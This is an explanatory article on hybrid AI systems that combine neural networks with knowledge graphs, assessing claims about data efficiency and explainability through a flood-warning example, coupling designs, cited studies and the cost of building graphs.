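# Combining neural networks with knowledge graphs: do hybrid systems need less data and explain themselves better?

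## What a hybrid of neural network and knowledge graph is, and what is claimed for it

A hybrid system combines a neural network, which is a program that learns a task from examples, with a knowledge graph, which is a store of facts in which named things are nodes and labelled links between them are edges. The network usually handles raw input such as text or photographs, and the graph supplies existing knowledge about the things in that input. Many researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic because the network works with numbers and the graph with symbols, meaning names and relations that a person can read. Advocates claim that hybrids need fewer training examples and can explain their output. They recommend them where examples are scarce and errors can do serious harm, as in medicine or emergency response.

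In an invented example, a control room receives the message "water rising at Mill Bridge" during heavy rain. Its knowledge graph holds the facts (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 9) and (Route 9, only access to, St Anne Hospital). The message does not mention a hospital, but the system should still warn that St Anne may be cut off and explain why.

### What the network learns

The neural network in this case decides whether a message reports a flood. It learns to do this from labelled examples, which are past messages that people have marked with the right answer ("flood", "power cut" or "no incident"), rather than from hand-written rules. The connections between its units have numbers called weights, which start out arbitrary. For each example, the network computes an answer, and a training procedure compares that answer with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After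 many repetitions, the network also gives sensible answers to wordings that were not in the examples, such as "the river is over the road".

The result is a mapping from inputs to answers, spread across all the weights. Inside the network, a word or a place is an embedding, a list of numbers. Saker, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* that a human observer cannot readily recognise what such numbers represent. The quality of the mapping also depends on the training examples. Suppose the control room trained a network to go straight from the message to the hospital at risk. It would need messages about Mill Bridge labelled "St Anne", messages about the next bridge labelled with the hospital behind that one, and so on through the county. There would be no examples to label for a bridge that has not flooded in living memory.

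Labelling data also costs money, up to 50 dollars for a single medical image according to *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, the report by Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues on a July 2025 seminar of 34 specialists at Dagstuhl, Germany.

### What the graph holds

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, which consists of two things and the relation between them. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) uses the common names head, relation and tail for the three positions. Triples that share a node form a chain that a program can follow, so the two facts about Mill Bridge link the bridge to the hospital. People can also read and correct a triple directly, whereas facts inside a language model's weights are hard to trace or verify. *GraphMERT* (2025) draws this contrast for sensitive domains in particular. If the county opens a second road to St Anne, somebody can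 correct the graph by deleting one triple, but a network that had learned the old fact from examples would need new examples and more training.

An ontology defines which kinds of things and relations the graph's triples may contain, and gives rules for what follows from them. For the control room, it might state that "carries" links a bridge to a road, that a hospital is a kind of building, and that no building is a bridge. A program can then reject (St Anne Hospital, carries, Route 9) as an error. It can also conclude that St Anne is a building, though nobody entered that fact.

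A rule leads from some facts to others, whatever names occur in them. Saker and colleagues give the simplest sort, square(x) → rectangle(x): anything that is a square is a rectangle. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, give one that joins two links into a third: the father of someone's mother is that person's grandfather. Mill Bridge needs a rule of the same build:

flooding(X) and carries(X, R) and only_access_to(R, F) → may_be_cut_off(F)

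The network reads the message and assigns a probability of, say, 0.9 to a flood. A step called entity linking then matches the words "Mill Bridge" to the right node in the graph. With X set to Mill Bridge, the rule gives Route 9 for R and St Anne for F, and the system issues its warning together with the chain that produced it. Even if the triples and the rule hold without exception, the warning is only as certain as the network's reading of the message, with a probability of 0.9.

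A rule can also combine several uncertain estimates. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an alarm that must sound for a burglary or an earthquake. One network estimates the chance of a burglary from a video, and another estimates the chance of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. If the estimates were 0.3 and 0.5, and the two events were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.65. Here nobody trains a network to recognise when an alarm is needed, because the rule defines that. There are several other ways to connect rules to networks, some of which use the rule only during training.

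### Where the idea comes from

The symbolic half succeeded commercially first, in expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and drew conclusions from them. Sources date this era differently. The German academy acatech places the lead of symbolic AI in the 1960s and 1970s, *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) puts a knowledge-based "first wave" in the 1980s, and *GraphMERT* describes the symbolic approach as dominant until the 1990s. There is less disagreement about why it faded. Writing knowledge down by hand was expensive, much of what experts know is hard to write down at all, and the systems coped badly with ambiguity and unforeseen situations. Neural networks had roughly the opposite strengths.

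Attempts to combine neural networks with symbolic methods go back decades. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of neurons in the language of logic. In 1994 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published KBANN, a system that built hand-written rules into a neural network, trained it on data and then extracted rules from it again. A yearly workshop on the subject began in 2005. Papers on the combination were rare at leading AI conferences until 2017. Sarker and colleagues searched five of these conferences from 2011 to 2020 and found 43 original papers, 40 of them from 2017 onwards.

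Web search brought knowledge graphs into everyday use. acatech's *Hybrid AI*, a December 2023 briefing from the Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists among its examples of hybrids Google's search engine as of 2020, which combined tools for navigating knowledge graphs with BERT, a neural language model.

### The two claims and who makes them

The first claim is that a hybrid needs fewer labelled examples than a neural network alone to reach a given accuracy. The second is that a hybrid can show why it gave a particular output in terms that a person can check.

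acatech makes both, and makes them most plainly. Its briefing has a credo: "What humans already know does not have to be learned from data." It promises systems that are explainable and "require less data for the learning process". The same briefing lists a lack of benchmarks among the field's difficulties, which means a shortage of agreed tests that could show whether the promise holds. It also uses "hybrid" broadly. Its other examples include AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and models that build in the laws of physics. These are real successes, but they tell us little about knowledge graphs.

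d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, two of the longest-standing advocates, start from the complaint that deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) requires "far too much data". They treat the data claim as something still to prove, and ask for standard benchmarks with a focus on learning from fewer data. On explanation they are more careful than most people who cite them. They concede the argument that a large knowledge base, taken as a whole, may be no easier to understand than a large network. Their claim concerns single cases, where a knowledge base offers a trace, the sequence of steps that led to this particular outcome. The newer *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* is bolder and promises "a more compact, data efficient system" as well as a more explainable one.

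Pascal Hitzler belongs to both of the groups already cited, and both use hopeful wording. Saker and colleagues write that one "would hope to do better" on small training sets and on explainability. The Dagstuhl report calls hybrids "inherently partially explainable" on the grounds that their symbolic components are explainable. The neural component is no more transparent than it was before.

The most recent of these claims is in Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, from November 2026, which describes a project with funding from the US Department of Energy. Its two case studies are weld inspection at a Pennsylvania manufacturer and the rebalancing of an assembly line with General Motors. In weld inspection, a neural network will spot a defect such as porosity (small gas holes in the weld), and a graph of welding rules will link it to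 a likely cause, such as a travel speed that is too fast. The university says the system can explain its recommendation because it can follow those links. The team is still building and testing the system, so the claim describes what it is intended to do.

A hybrid is claimed to need less data because the network does not have to learn from examples what the graph already supplies. In the Mill Bridge case, it only has to learn what a flood report looks like, and that skill carries over to every bridge in the county. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (November 2026), Marra, Genevès and colleagues argue more formally that knowledge in the form of constraints shrinks the set of possible mappings that training has to choose from. They add that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a system worse, and they call the data saving a "research hypothesis",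 even after three decades of work on such systems. A year earlier, the DeepLog paper, with Giuseppe Marra as a senior author, had listed data efficiency among the things that the field "promises". Hitzler and colleagues note that acquiring the knowledge, representing it and checking its relevance all take resources.

Hybrids are said to explain themselves better because their triples and rules consist of terms that people chose. A conclusion drawn from them comes with a chain of reasoning that people can read, which researchers call an explanation path. A dispatcher who knows nothing about neural networks can check whether Route 9 is the only road to St Anne, and can overrule the warning if it is not.

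Researchers have claimed interpretability more often than learning from small data. Of the 43 conference papers, Saker and colleagues counted 25 that addressed interpretability and only 7 that addressed learning from small data. They relied mostly on the papers' own descriptions of the work, so the counts reflect what researchers claimed and don't show how often the systems delivered it.

### The case against the graph

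The strongest opposition comes from people who think built-in knowledge is a distraction. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed seven decades of AI research and concluded that general-purpose methods that can use ever more computing power clearly outperform others in the end. He attributes this to the steadily falling price of computation. Building in human knowledge helps within the span of one research project, but over a slightly longer time far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those with built-in knowledge. On this view, the control room should do without the graph and wait for a larger model.

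*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) takes a more moderate position and tests it. Foundation models are very large networks already trained on general data, which users can instruct in words. On five benchmarks, the researchers compared hybrids whose neural part they had trained for the task with hybrids that used an instructed foundation model instead, without further training. The trained versions were more accurate on adding handwritten digits, on handwritten formulas and on identifying leaves, by 11 to 31 percentage points. The instructed versions were more accurate on family relationships in text, by 39 points, and on questions about pictured objects, by 15. On four of the benchmarks, the researchers also plotted accuracy against model size, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. The largest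 models overtook the trained systems on family relationships and pictured objects but still fell short on the digits and, by a wide margin, on the leaves. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the comparison probably understates what instruction alone can do now.

This weakens the data claim, or at least changes the baseline for judging it. If a foundation model can recognise a flood report with no labelled examples, a graph can do little to reduce the data needed for that part of the job. This doesn't make the symbolic half unnecessary. Stein and colleagues kept an explicit program to reason over what the model recognised, and they value it for its reliability and for symbols that people can inspect. A larger model also helps little with facts missing from its training data. That data will cover the fact that floods close roads, but it may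 well not include the fact that Route 9 is the only way to St Anne. Someone has to supply that fact and keep it current, in a graph or in some other form.

### Three questions inside the two claims

Discussions of hybrids often move from the claim that the knowledge graph helps to the claims that it reduces the data needed and provides explanations, but each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim that the graph raises accuracy is the easiest to settle. We can train the system on the same labels with and without the graph, run both versions on the same messages, and count the correct warnings. The effect may differ between parts of the task. The two triples help a great deal in linking the bridge to the hospital, but not in telling a flood report from a remark about the tide. A graph can also lower accuracy. If it omits a back road to St Anne, the system will raise false alarms however well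 the network reads the messages.

To measure how many labels a hybrid saves, one fixes the accuracy and compares how many labelled messages each system needs to reach it. This requires a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labelled examples. A two-point gain in accuracy at a single training size doesn't show how many labels the hybrid saves. The network alone might match that gain with a few hundred more labels, or it might need more than anyone could collect, depending on how steeply its curve is still rising. The baseline also matters, because a hybrid that needs fewer labels than a network trained from scratch may not need fewer than a foundation model.

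The claim about explanation depends on whether the path that the system displays describes what it computed. Suppose that nearly all the flood reports among the training messages came from Mill Bridge, and that the network has learned to treat the name as a sign of a flood. The message "resurfacing finished at Mill Bridge" then sets off a warning, with the same chain through Route 9 to the hospital. Every link in the chain is true of the county, but there was no flood. Marra and colleagues make the general point that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but "do not by themselves explain how the neural component produced its ...". The problem is worse if the designers used the graph only as a training signal, because no symbolic step then runs when the message comes in, and any path on the dispatcher's screen is one they added afterwards.

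## Choosing how to connect the network to the graph

A designer can use a knowledge graph in four ways: as extra input to the neural network, as a penalty during training, as a reasoning step on the network's outputs, or as data from which a program learns new rules. The choice determines whether the system still uses the graph when the message from Mill Bridge arrives, and therefore whether it has a chain of steps to show the dispatcher. It also determines how much damage one wrong fact or rule can do.

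### Feeding the graph to the network as input

A neural network computes with numbers, so the triples first have to become numbers. TransE, an early and simple method, gives every thing and every relation an embedding of the same length. It adjusts these embeddings until, for each true triple,

first thing + relation ≈ second thing

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with Mill Bridge at (1, 2) and "carries" at (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3). If Route 9 is at (4, 3), the triple (Mill Bridge, carries, Route 9) fits perfectly. If Route 12 is at (4, 6), it is a distance of 3 from the sum, so the method treats the link as unlikely. Training starts from arbitrary numbers. For each true triple, the program makes a false one by swapping in a random thing, then adjusts the numbers until the true triple fits better than the false one by a set margin.

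TransE's rule, A + r = B, handles some relations poorly. DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, describe its relations as one-to-one translations. If Mill Bridge carries both Route 9 and a cycle path, both should be placed at (4, 3), so the road and the cycle path have the same coordinates. A relation that runs in both directions, such as "next to", causes a worse problem. If A + r = B and B + r = A, then 2r = 0, so r is zero and all neighbours are placed at the same point. Later methods such as ComplEx represent relations in richer ways to avoid this.

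Embeddings need a graph with many triples, but no rules or labelled messages. They also take up little space, since a graph of 800,000 things with 100 numbers each needs 80 million numbers, far fewer than most current language models. But a false triple shifts the numbers of the things around it, and nobody can find the error by reading those numbers. If the county opens a second road to St Anne, deleting the outdated triple doesn't change the embeddings until somebody retrains them.

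Embeddings can also propose links that the graph lacks, because the sum of an entity's vector and a relation's vector may land near an entity that no triple links to them. Some of these proposals will be nonsense, such as a hospital that carries a road. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, note that training makes correct links more likely but doesn't guarantee them. They suggest checking each proposal against the ontology afterwards and removing those that violate it.

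A graph neural network, which updates each node's numbers from those of its neighbours, keeps more of the graph's structure. Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *QA-GNN*, built one into a system for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the question is which hospital a flood at Mill Bridge may cut off, and St Anne is one of the choices. The system handles each choice separately:

1. It joins the question and the choice into one text, and a language model turns that text into an embedding.
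2. It links the names in the text to nodes, here Mill Bridge and St Anne, and retrieves every node on a path of up to two links between them. This brings in Route 9.
3. The language model scores how relevant each retrieved node is to the text, and the system keeps the 200 best.
4. It adds a node that stands for the text itself and links it to the nodes that the text mentions.
5. Over several rounds, every node in this small graph updates its numbers from its neighbours.
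6. A final small network computes the probability of the choice from the language model's embedding, the text node's numbers and a summary of the other nodes.

The update in step 5 is

new numbers of node t = f(Σ α × m) + old numbers of node t

where the sum runs over the neighbours of t and t itself. Each m is a message that depends on the neighbour's numbers and the type of the link. Each α is a weight that depends, among other things, on the relevance scores from step 3. After two rounds, information about Mill Bridge has reached St Anne by way of Route 9. Training adjusts the language model and the graph neural network together, from questions with known answers.

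This takes more computation than looking up an embedding. Step 3 requires one language-model score per node, and following three links instead of two in ConceptNet, a general graph of about 800,000 nodes, brought in more than 400 nodes on average. Message passing takes little computation, because its time does not grow with the number of relation types. In MHGRN, an earlier system of the same kind, the time grew with the square of that number.

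Yasunaga and colleagues report that QA-GNN beat a language model trained on the same questions by 4.7 percentage points, and the best earlier combination of language model and graph by 2.3. On questions with a negation ("which of these is not ..."), QA-GNN gained 4.6 points over the language model, while earlier combinations gained 0.6. These comparisons use one training size and language models that are now old, so they don't measure how many labels QA-GNN saves, though a learning curve might still show a saving.

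The coupling helps less with explanation. One can display the links with the largest weights, but no rule derives the answer from them, and only a separate test can show whether they account for the answer. The effect of a wrong triple is also unpredictable. The system may follow the triple, or it may override it because the language model's embedding goes straight into step 6. A corrected link takes effect with the next question, because the system retrieves the links afresh each time. The same is true of graph retrieval, in which a large language model receives triples as text.

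### Turning rules into a training penalty

A designer who has rules as well as triples can use the rules to correct the network while it learns. Suppose the control room's network gives three separate yes-or-no estimates for a message: 0.7 that it reports a flood, 0.2 that it reports a power cut, and 0.1 that it reports no incident. These estimates add up to 1, but separate estimates don't have to. The rule is that exactly one of the three labels applies.

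If the estimates are independent, the probability that the rule holds is the sum over the three permitted cases:

- flood only: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- power cut only: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- no incident only: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total is 0.582. The constraint loss is the negative natural logarithm of that total, −ln 0.582 ≈ 0.54, and researchers call this version semantic loss. Training then minimises

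total loss = label loss + λ × constraint loss

where the label loss measures disagreement with the labels, and λ is a number that the designer picks to set how much the rule counts.

The constraint loss is zero when the estimates are 1, 0 and 0, and also when they are 0, 0 and 1, so it pushes the network to choose one answer without indicating which is right. It therefore needs no labels, and the control room can compute it on thousands of old messages that nobody has labeled. This is how the coupling could support the claim that hybrid systems need less data. It doesn't help explain the network's answers, because no rule runs when a message comes in.

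The rule that each message has exactly one label is wrong for some messages. "Mill Bridge under water, lights out in the village" reports both a flood and a power cut. If the network correctly gives the labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the probability of the rule is only about 0.17 and the constraint loss rises to 1.76, so training penalizes a correct prediction. With a small λ and enough labelled messages of this sort, the labels can outweigh the rule. With a large λ or few such messages, the network learns to leave out one of the two emergencies.

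Computing the loss can be slow because the number of output combinations grows quickly. Three yes-or-no outputs have eight combinations, and twenty have more than a million. To avoid listing them, researchers compile the rule into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that gives the same total. Compiling happens only once, but the time and memory it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the rule set. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, compiled whole ontologies this way with a limit of ten minutes each, and some with no more than 25 kinds of thing and 25 relations exceeded it. But on large graphs, their compiled circuit, running on a graphics processor, checked facts against the ontology almost a thousand times faster than two standard reasoning programs.

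The same researchers tested the penalty on artificial data. They generated an ontology with ten mutually exclusive kinds of thing and five relations, then four datasets of varying difficulty that obeyed it. From each input, a small network had to identify the kinds of two things and the relations between them. It trained on 1,000 examples and was tested on 500 others. Without the penalty, the network's outputs obeyed the ontology in 31% of cases on the best dataset and in fewer than 1% on the worst. With the penalty, at least 97.8% of outputs obeyed the ontology on every dataset.

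The penalty did not improve accuracy. On the first dataset the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false answers, was 0.651 without the penalty and between 0.645 and 0.648 with it. On the hardest dataset, with the largest λ, every output obeyed the rules but only 6% were right in every detail. In another version, background knowledge supplied each entity's type and the network predicted only the relations. The network without the penalty was then already consistent in 69% to 89% of cases, and adding the penalty made no clear difference. Because the data came from the ontology, every rule held without exception, which would not be true in a real county.

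### Running rules on the network's outputs

In the third coupling the rules stay in place after training, as a symbolic layer through which the network's outputs must pass. DeepProbLog is the best-known example. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can carry probabilities, by letting neural networks supply those probabilities. For Mill Bridge, one network might estimate a probability of 0.8 that the message reports a flood, and another a probability of 0.9 that the place it mentions is Mill Bridge. The two triples and the rule from the control room do the rest:

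P(warning for St Anne) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The product comes from a sum over possible worlds, where each world is one combination of the uncertain facts being true or false. *DEEPGRAPHLOG for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (Kikaj, Marra and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. There are four worlds here: flood and right place (0.72), flood but wrong place (0.08), right place but no flood (0.18), and neither (0.02). The program adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the rule produces a warning, and only the first one does.

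Multiplying the two estimates is correct only if they are independent, and often they are not, because one garbled radio message makes both readings doubtful. With estimates of 0.8 and 0.9, the true probability could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8, which hardly matters. With five estimates of 0.9, the product is 0.59, but the true probability could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A dispatcher who acts only above some threshold should know that the figure depends on the assumption of independence.

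Training can pass errors back through the rule to both networks. Suppose someone has marked an old message only with "St Anne at risk". The program computes 0.72, compares it with the label, and adjusts the networks to raise both estimates a little. Neither network needs labels of its own, so this coupling gives the strongest support for the claim that hybrid systems need less data. The usual demonstration is a task in which the system sees two handwritten digits and learns from their sum alone. However, a correct sum does not prove that the system identified either digit correctly. When networks satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts, they are said to have learned reasoning shortcuts, which matter more for the explanations than for the warnings.

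Kikaj and colleagues tested such learning on a family tree. The system had to learn who was whose father and mother from labels that stated only who was whose grandfather, plus rules that linked the relations. It reached F1 scores above 98 out of 100, while a graph neural network alone stayed below 60. This comparison overstates the benefit of the rules, because the network alone had neither labels for fathers and mothers nor any way to connect the grandfather labels to them. Their block-stacking planning task tests the effect of a rule more fairly. Two graph neural networks in sequence decided correctly in 75% of cases whether a single move could complete a valid tower. Adding one rule between them, that no block may go on top of glass, raised this to 100%.

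DeepGraphLog addresses the independence problem by letting a graph neural network compute the probability of one fact from others, so the facts no longer have to be independent. But compiling into a circuit doesn't work when a query involves a fact whose probability is computed this way. The program has to go through the possible worlds one at a time and run the network in each, and twenty uncertain facts make more than a million worlds.

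*Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) found that even the ordinary version can be slow. It compared DeepProbLog with two other general-purpose toolkits on four small tasks. Scallop also applies rules to network outputs but can save time by keeping only the most probable derivations. DomiKnowS mainly treats rules as constraints during training. The table gives training time per example and memory use.

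| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 5.8 ms, 740 MB | 6.5 ms, 581 MB | 37.7 ms, 574 MB |
| People and the places they work in (random data) | 20.7 ms, 3,767 MB | 1.5 ms, 297 MB | 14.9 ms, 577 MB |
| Properties of two lists of numbers | 5.5 ms, 1,588 MB | 0.9 ms, 345 MB | 77.5 ms, 1,039 MB |
| "Is there a red shape above a blue circle?" | 755.1 ms, 1,346 MB | 13.2 ms, 768 MB | 81.0 ms, 1,413 MB |

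The last row had 1,000 training images. One pass through them takes DeepProbLog more than twelve minutes and Scallop thirteen seconds. For a control room that receives a few messages a minute, the delay on a single message would be harmless, and the slowness matters almost entirely during training. Sinha and colleagues describe hybrids as data-efficient, but their comparison covers speed and memory and gives no figures for accuracy or labels saved. It is more useful on the programming work involved. The toolkits mostly leave the programmer to convert raw data into a form that the rules can use. DeepProbLog could not train on two separate questions about the same input, and in DomiKnowS the programmer had to spell out every possible query in advance.

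A symbolic layer can also forbid outputs. If it rules out all but the three permitted combinations for the control room's message, it can divide each of their estimates by the total of 0.582, which gives 0.87 for a flood, 0.09 for a power cut and 0.04 for no incident. Lazzari and colleagues used a more elaborate layer of this kind, in which the network sets the weights inside the circuit itself. It can only produce outputs that the ontology allows. It also had the highest F1 score on all four datasets, for example 0.775 against 0.687 for the plain network on the second. They attribute this partly to the layer's ability to represent dependence between outputs. DeepProbLog was almost perfectly consistent on the same data but scored below the plain network on all four datasets. Lazzari and colleagues had to write its program by hand because ontologies do not translate easily into its language,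 which may explain some of the gap.

A wrong rule does the most harm here. A layer that permits only one label cannot give the right answer for the message about the flood and the power cut, however many labelled messages contradict the rule. A missing fact, such as the back road to St Anne, still causes a false alarm, and the 0.72 probability doesn't reflect the omission. A designer can reduce the harm by giving the fact or rule a probability. If entries marked "only access" are correct 95% of the time, the warning's probability drops to 0.72 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68.

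However, errors are easier to find than in the first two couplings, because each warning comes with the triples and the rule behind it. This trace is the basis for calling the coupling explainable, but it starts from the networks' outputs, 0.8 and 0.9, and doesn't show how the networks produced them. Correcting a faulty rule takes effect immediately if the networks learned from their own labels. If they learned through the rule, they may have adapted to it, in which case they also need retraining.

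### Learning the rules from the graph

The second and third couplings assume that somebody has written the rules. A rule miner extracts them from the triples. Suppose the county's graph records which villages and hospitals lie on which roads, and which hospital serves each village. A miner might find this pattern:

on_road(V, R) and on_road(H, R) → served_by(V, H)

The system judges the pattern by counting how often it holds. If 40 village-hospital pairs lie on the same road, and the graph contains the served_by triple for 34 of them, the rule's confidence is 34/40 = 0.85. The system can then propose a hospital for a village that has none on record, giving 0.85 as the confidence and the two road triples as the explanation. AMIE and AnyBURL are well-known programs of this type. DeLong and colleagues describe a successor, SAFRAN, that attaches such rules, with their confidence, to every prediction.

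For each of the six exceptions, the triple may be absent because it is false or because nobody entered it, and the graph alone cannot settle which. If three of the six villages are in fact served by the hospital on their road, the true confidence is 37/40, or about 0.93. The measured confidence can just as easily be too high. If a clerk filled in served_by from a road map, the clerk would have created the pattern that the miner then finds.

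This coupling needs a large, fairly clean graph but no labelled messages. Searching for rules takes a lot of computation. With 100 relation types, there are a million ways to combine two links into a third, even ignoring the direction of the links, and a hundred million ways to combine three links into a fourth. DeLong and colleagues report that rule-based methods often have trouble with very large graphs and do not always predict as well as embeddings. However, a person can read a bad rule and delete it, which is impossible with a bad region of an embedding space.

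Of the two approaches to predicting missing links, Chiatti and colleagues say that embeddings rely more on learning, while rule learners offer better assurances and a better interface to people. They add that a system using the graph only as a source of data learns from data alone, because no further knowledge has entered it. The mined rule about villages and hospitals contains nothing that the triples did not already hold. Mining it saves an expert the work of writing it down, but whether it reduces the need for labelled messages depends on how the designer then uses it, for example in a constraint loss or a symbolic layer. The claim about explanation is sounder, at least for new links.

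A compromise between writing rules and mining them is for a person to list candidates and for the system to learn during training how much weight to give each one. Kikaj and colleagues gave their system several patterns that might matter for classifying graphs, such as a loop of four nodes, and assigned each a probability. During training, the probability of the four-node loop rose to 1.0 for the one class defined by that loop and fell to 0.0 for the others. Language models can also draft candidate rules, but Sinha and colleagues warn that the drafts need checking because such models invent things.

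### Kautz's types and the RAIL scales

Papers often describe a hybrid's design with a number from one to six. The numbers come from a talk that the computer scientist Henry Kautz gave at the AAAI conference in 2020.

| Type | Kautz's notation | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols enter a network as numbers, and its output becomes symbols again | A network that reads words as embeddings |
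| 2 | Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network for some decisions | AlphaGo |
| 3 | Neuro;Symbolic | A network and a reasoner do different parts of the task and exchange results | Answering questions about pictured objects |
| 4 | Neuro:Symbolic → Neuro | Training builds symbolic knowledge into the network | A network that learns to do calculus |
| 5 | Neuro_Symbolic | Logic acts as a constraint on what the network learns | Logic Tensor Networks |
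| 6 | Neuro[Symbolic] | A network calls a reasoner as one of its own parts | A warehouse robot whose network calls a route planner |

The robot illustration comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*, by Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, which also writes some of the types as formulas. With f for the network and g for the symbolic program, type 1 is y = f(x), type 2 is y = g(x, f(z)), and type 6 is y = f(x, g(z)). Types 2 and 6 differ only in which part calls the other. This matters to a builder because the calling part decides whether to use the result.

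Embeddings as input are roughly type 1, a constraint loss is type 5, and a symbolic layer comes closest to type 3. DeLong and colleagues put rule learners near types 3 and 4. The numbers are a loose guide to where a system's rules are, since sources define the types differently. One survey describes type 4 as knowledge compiled into the network's weights, while DeLong and colleagues describe it as knowledge compiled into the training set. For type 5, the survey places the logic in the loss function, and DeLong and colleagues place it in the network's structure.

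Bougzime and colleagues rank the architectures on criteria such as generalisation and interpretability, and they rank a design with several networks built around one symbolic component first. They based the ranking on a qualitative reading of the literature, without a common test, so it is a weak reason to prefer one design over another.

The RAIL principles of August 2026 replace types with four scales: reasoning (from implicit to formal), assurances (from none to verified by design), interfacing (from bare numbers to symbols with exact meanings), and learning (from fixed knowledge, to learning from data, to systems that revise their own knowledge). The principles come from 17 researchers, including d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, after another seminar at Dagstuhl. The scales are useful as questions to ask about a design, because a system can be strong on one and weak on another. For example, AlphaProof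 guarantees that its mathematical proofs are correct but cannot explain why it tried a particular step.

The ratings on the assurance scale from Chiatti and colleagues are still too coarse to decide between close alternatives. The scale puts constraint losses and layers that exclude forbidden outputs together in the middle. But when Lazzari and colleagues tested both with the kinds of thing already known, the constraint loss left up to 32% of outputs inconsistent, and the layer left none. Chiatti and colleagues call their work "only a qualitative treatment" and ask others for formal definitions and metrics. They also warn, when discussing systems with built-in laws of physics, that assurances weaken if the assumed structure is wrong.

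### An early attempt to count kept promises

The only large attempt to find out which ways of connecting a network to a graph are effective is now mainly of historical interest. Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, narrowed 21,462 search results to 59 studies of hybrids that take text as input. They recorded which of five goals each study had met: reasoning, handling inputs unlike the training data, interpretability, needing less training data, and transfer to new subject areas. They could then calculate the share of goals met by each kind of design.

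Studies in which rules or logic operated openly during or after training met 51 of 135 possible goals, or 37.8%. Studies in which the symbols were absorbed into the network's numbers, which the review calls implicit reasoning, met 53 of 180, or 29.4%. The 23 studies that used symbols only as input to the network met 26 of 115, or 22.6%. This is the order one would expect from how each approach connects symbols to the network, but Hamilton and colleagues still summed up their answer as "we are not there yet".

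The measure is weak evidence because it counted a goal as met whenever a study reported meeting it. Nobody reran the systems, and more than 80% of the studies gave no source code or no details of the computers used. Goals that a study didn't mention counted as unmet, so a team that built a better question-answering system but never mentioned transfer to new subjects scored zero for transfer, whatever its system could do. Twelve studies scored zero on all five goals, and Hamilton and colleagues stress that many researchers were not aiming for these goals.

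The comparison between designs is also flawed because reasoning is one of the five goals, and a team that has put explicit rules into its system is likely to describe it as reasoning. Part of the advantage of explicit rules may therefore come from how teams describe their systems. The groups are also small. The gap between 29.4% and 37.8% amounts to about eleven goals out of 135, and four studies that used both kinds of reasoning appear to count in both groups. According to the review's abstract, systems with logic compiled into the network have the best record. In its own table, however, they score 29.5%, behind systems in which network and reasoner cooperate (40%) and those in which a symbolic program calls a network (45%, from only four studies).

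Nearly every study also used its own dataset, so a benefit found in one but not another may reflect an easier task. Interpretability was reported by 20 of the 59 studies, and 15 reported needing less data. One of the 15, a system that answers questions about objects in pictures, matched its rivals with a tenth of the training images, but it used synthetic pictures and a hand-written language for its reasoning steps.

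## Building the graph and counting its cost

All of these designs need a graph. To build it, the control room has to turn road maps, hospital records and the knowledge of its older dispatchers into triples, which can take far longer than training the network. A mistake at any step eventually causes a false warning or a missed one.

### Choosing the questions

Builders often start from competency questions, which are questions in ordinary words that people must be able to answer from the finished graph. "Which hospitals lose their only road if Mill Bridge floods?" requires bridges, roads, hospitals and the relation "only access to", but not the bridge's architect. Builders can later test the graph by running each question as a query and comparing the result with what a dispatcher knows. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) also describes the alternative of deriving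 the kinds of things and relations from a collection of texts.

The usual mistake is to leave out a question the graph needs to answer. If nobody asks whether an ambulance can use a detour, the graph won't record weight limits. A back lane with a three-tonne limit then counts as a second road to St Anne, so the system gives no warning when the bridge floods.

### Reusing public graphs

Wikidata, which volunteers edit, is the obvious first source. According to *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026), it held about 1.62 billion statements on 1 January 2025, about a fifth of which carried qualifiers, or notes such as the dates between which a statement is true. A program that ignores the qualifiers may list a hospital that closed years ago. ConceptNet supplies everyday knowledge, and medical vocabularies such as MeSH supply standard names for diseases and drugs. The US Open Knowledge Network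 uses shared identifiers to link more than 40 public graphs, including MeSH and a graph that gives the locations of streams, water bodies and wells.

A US county could take its rivers from there, but somebody local would still have to supply the triple about Route 9.

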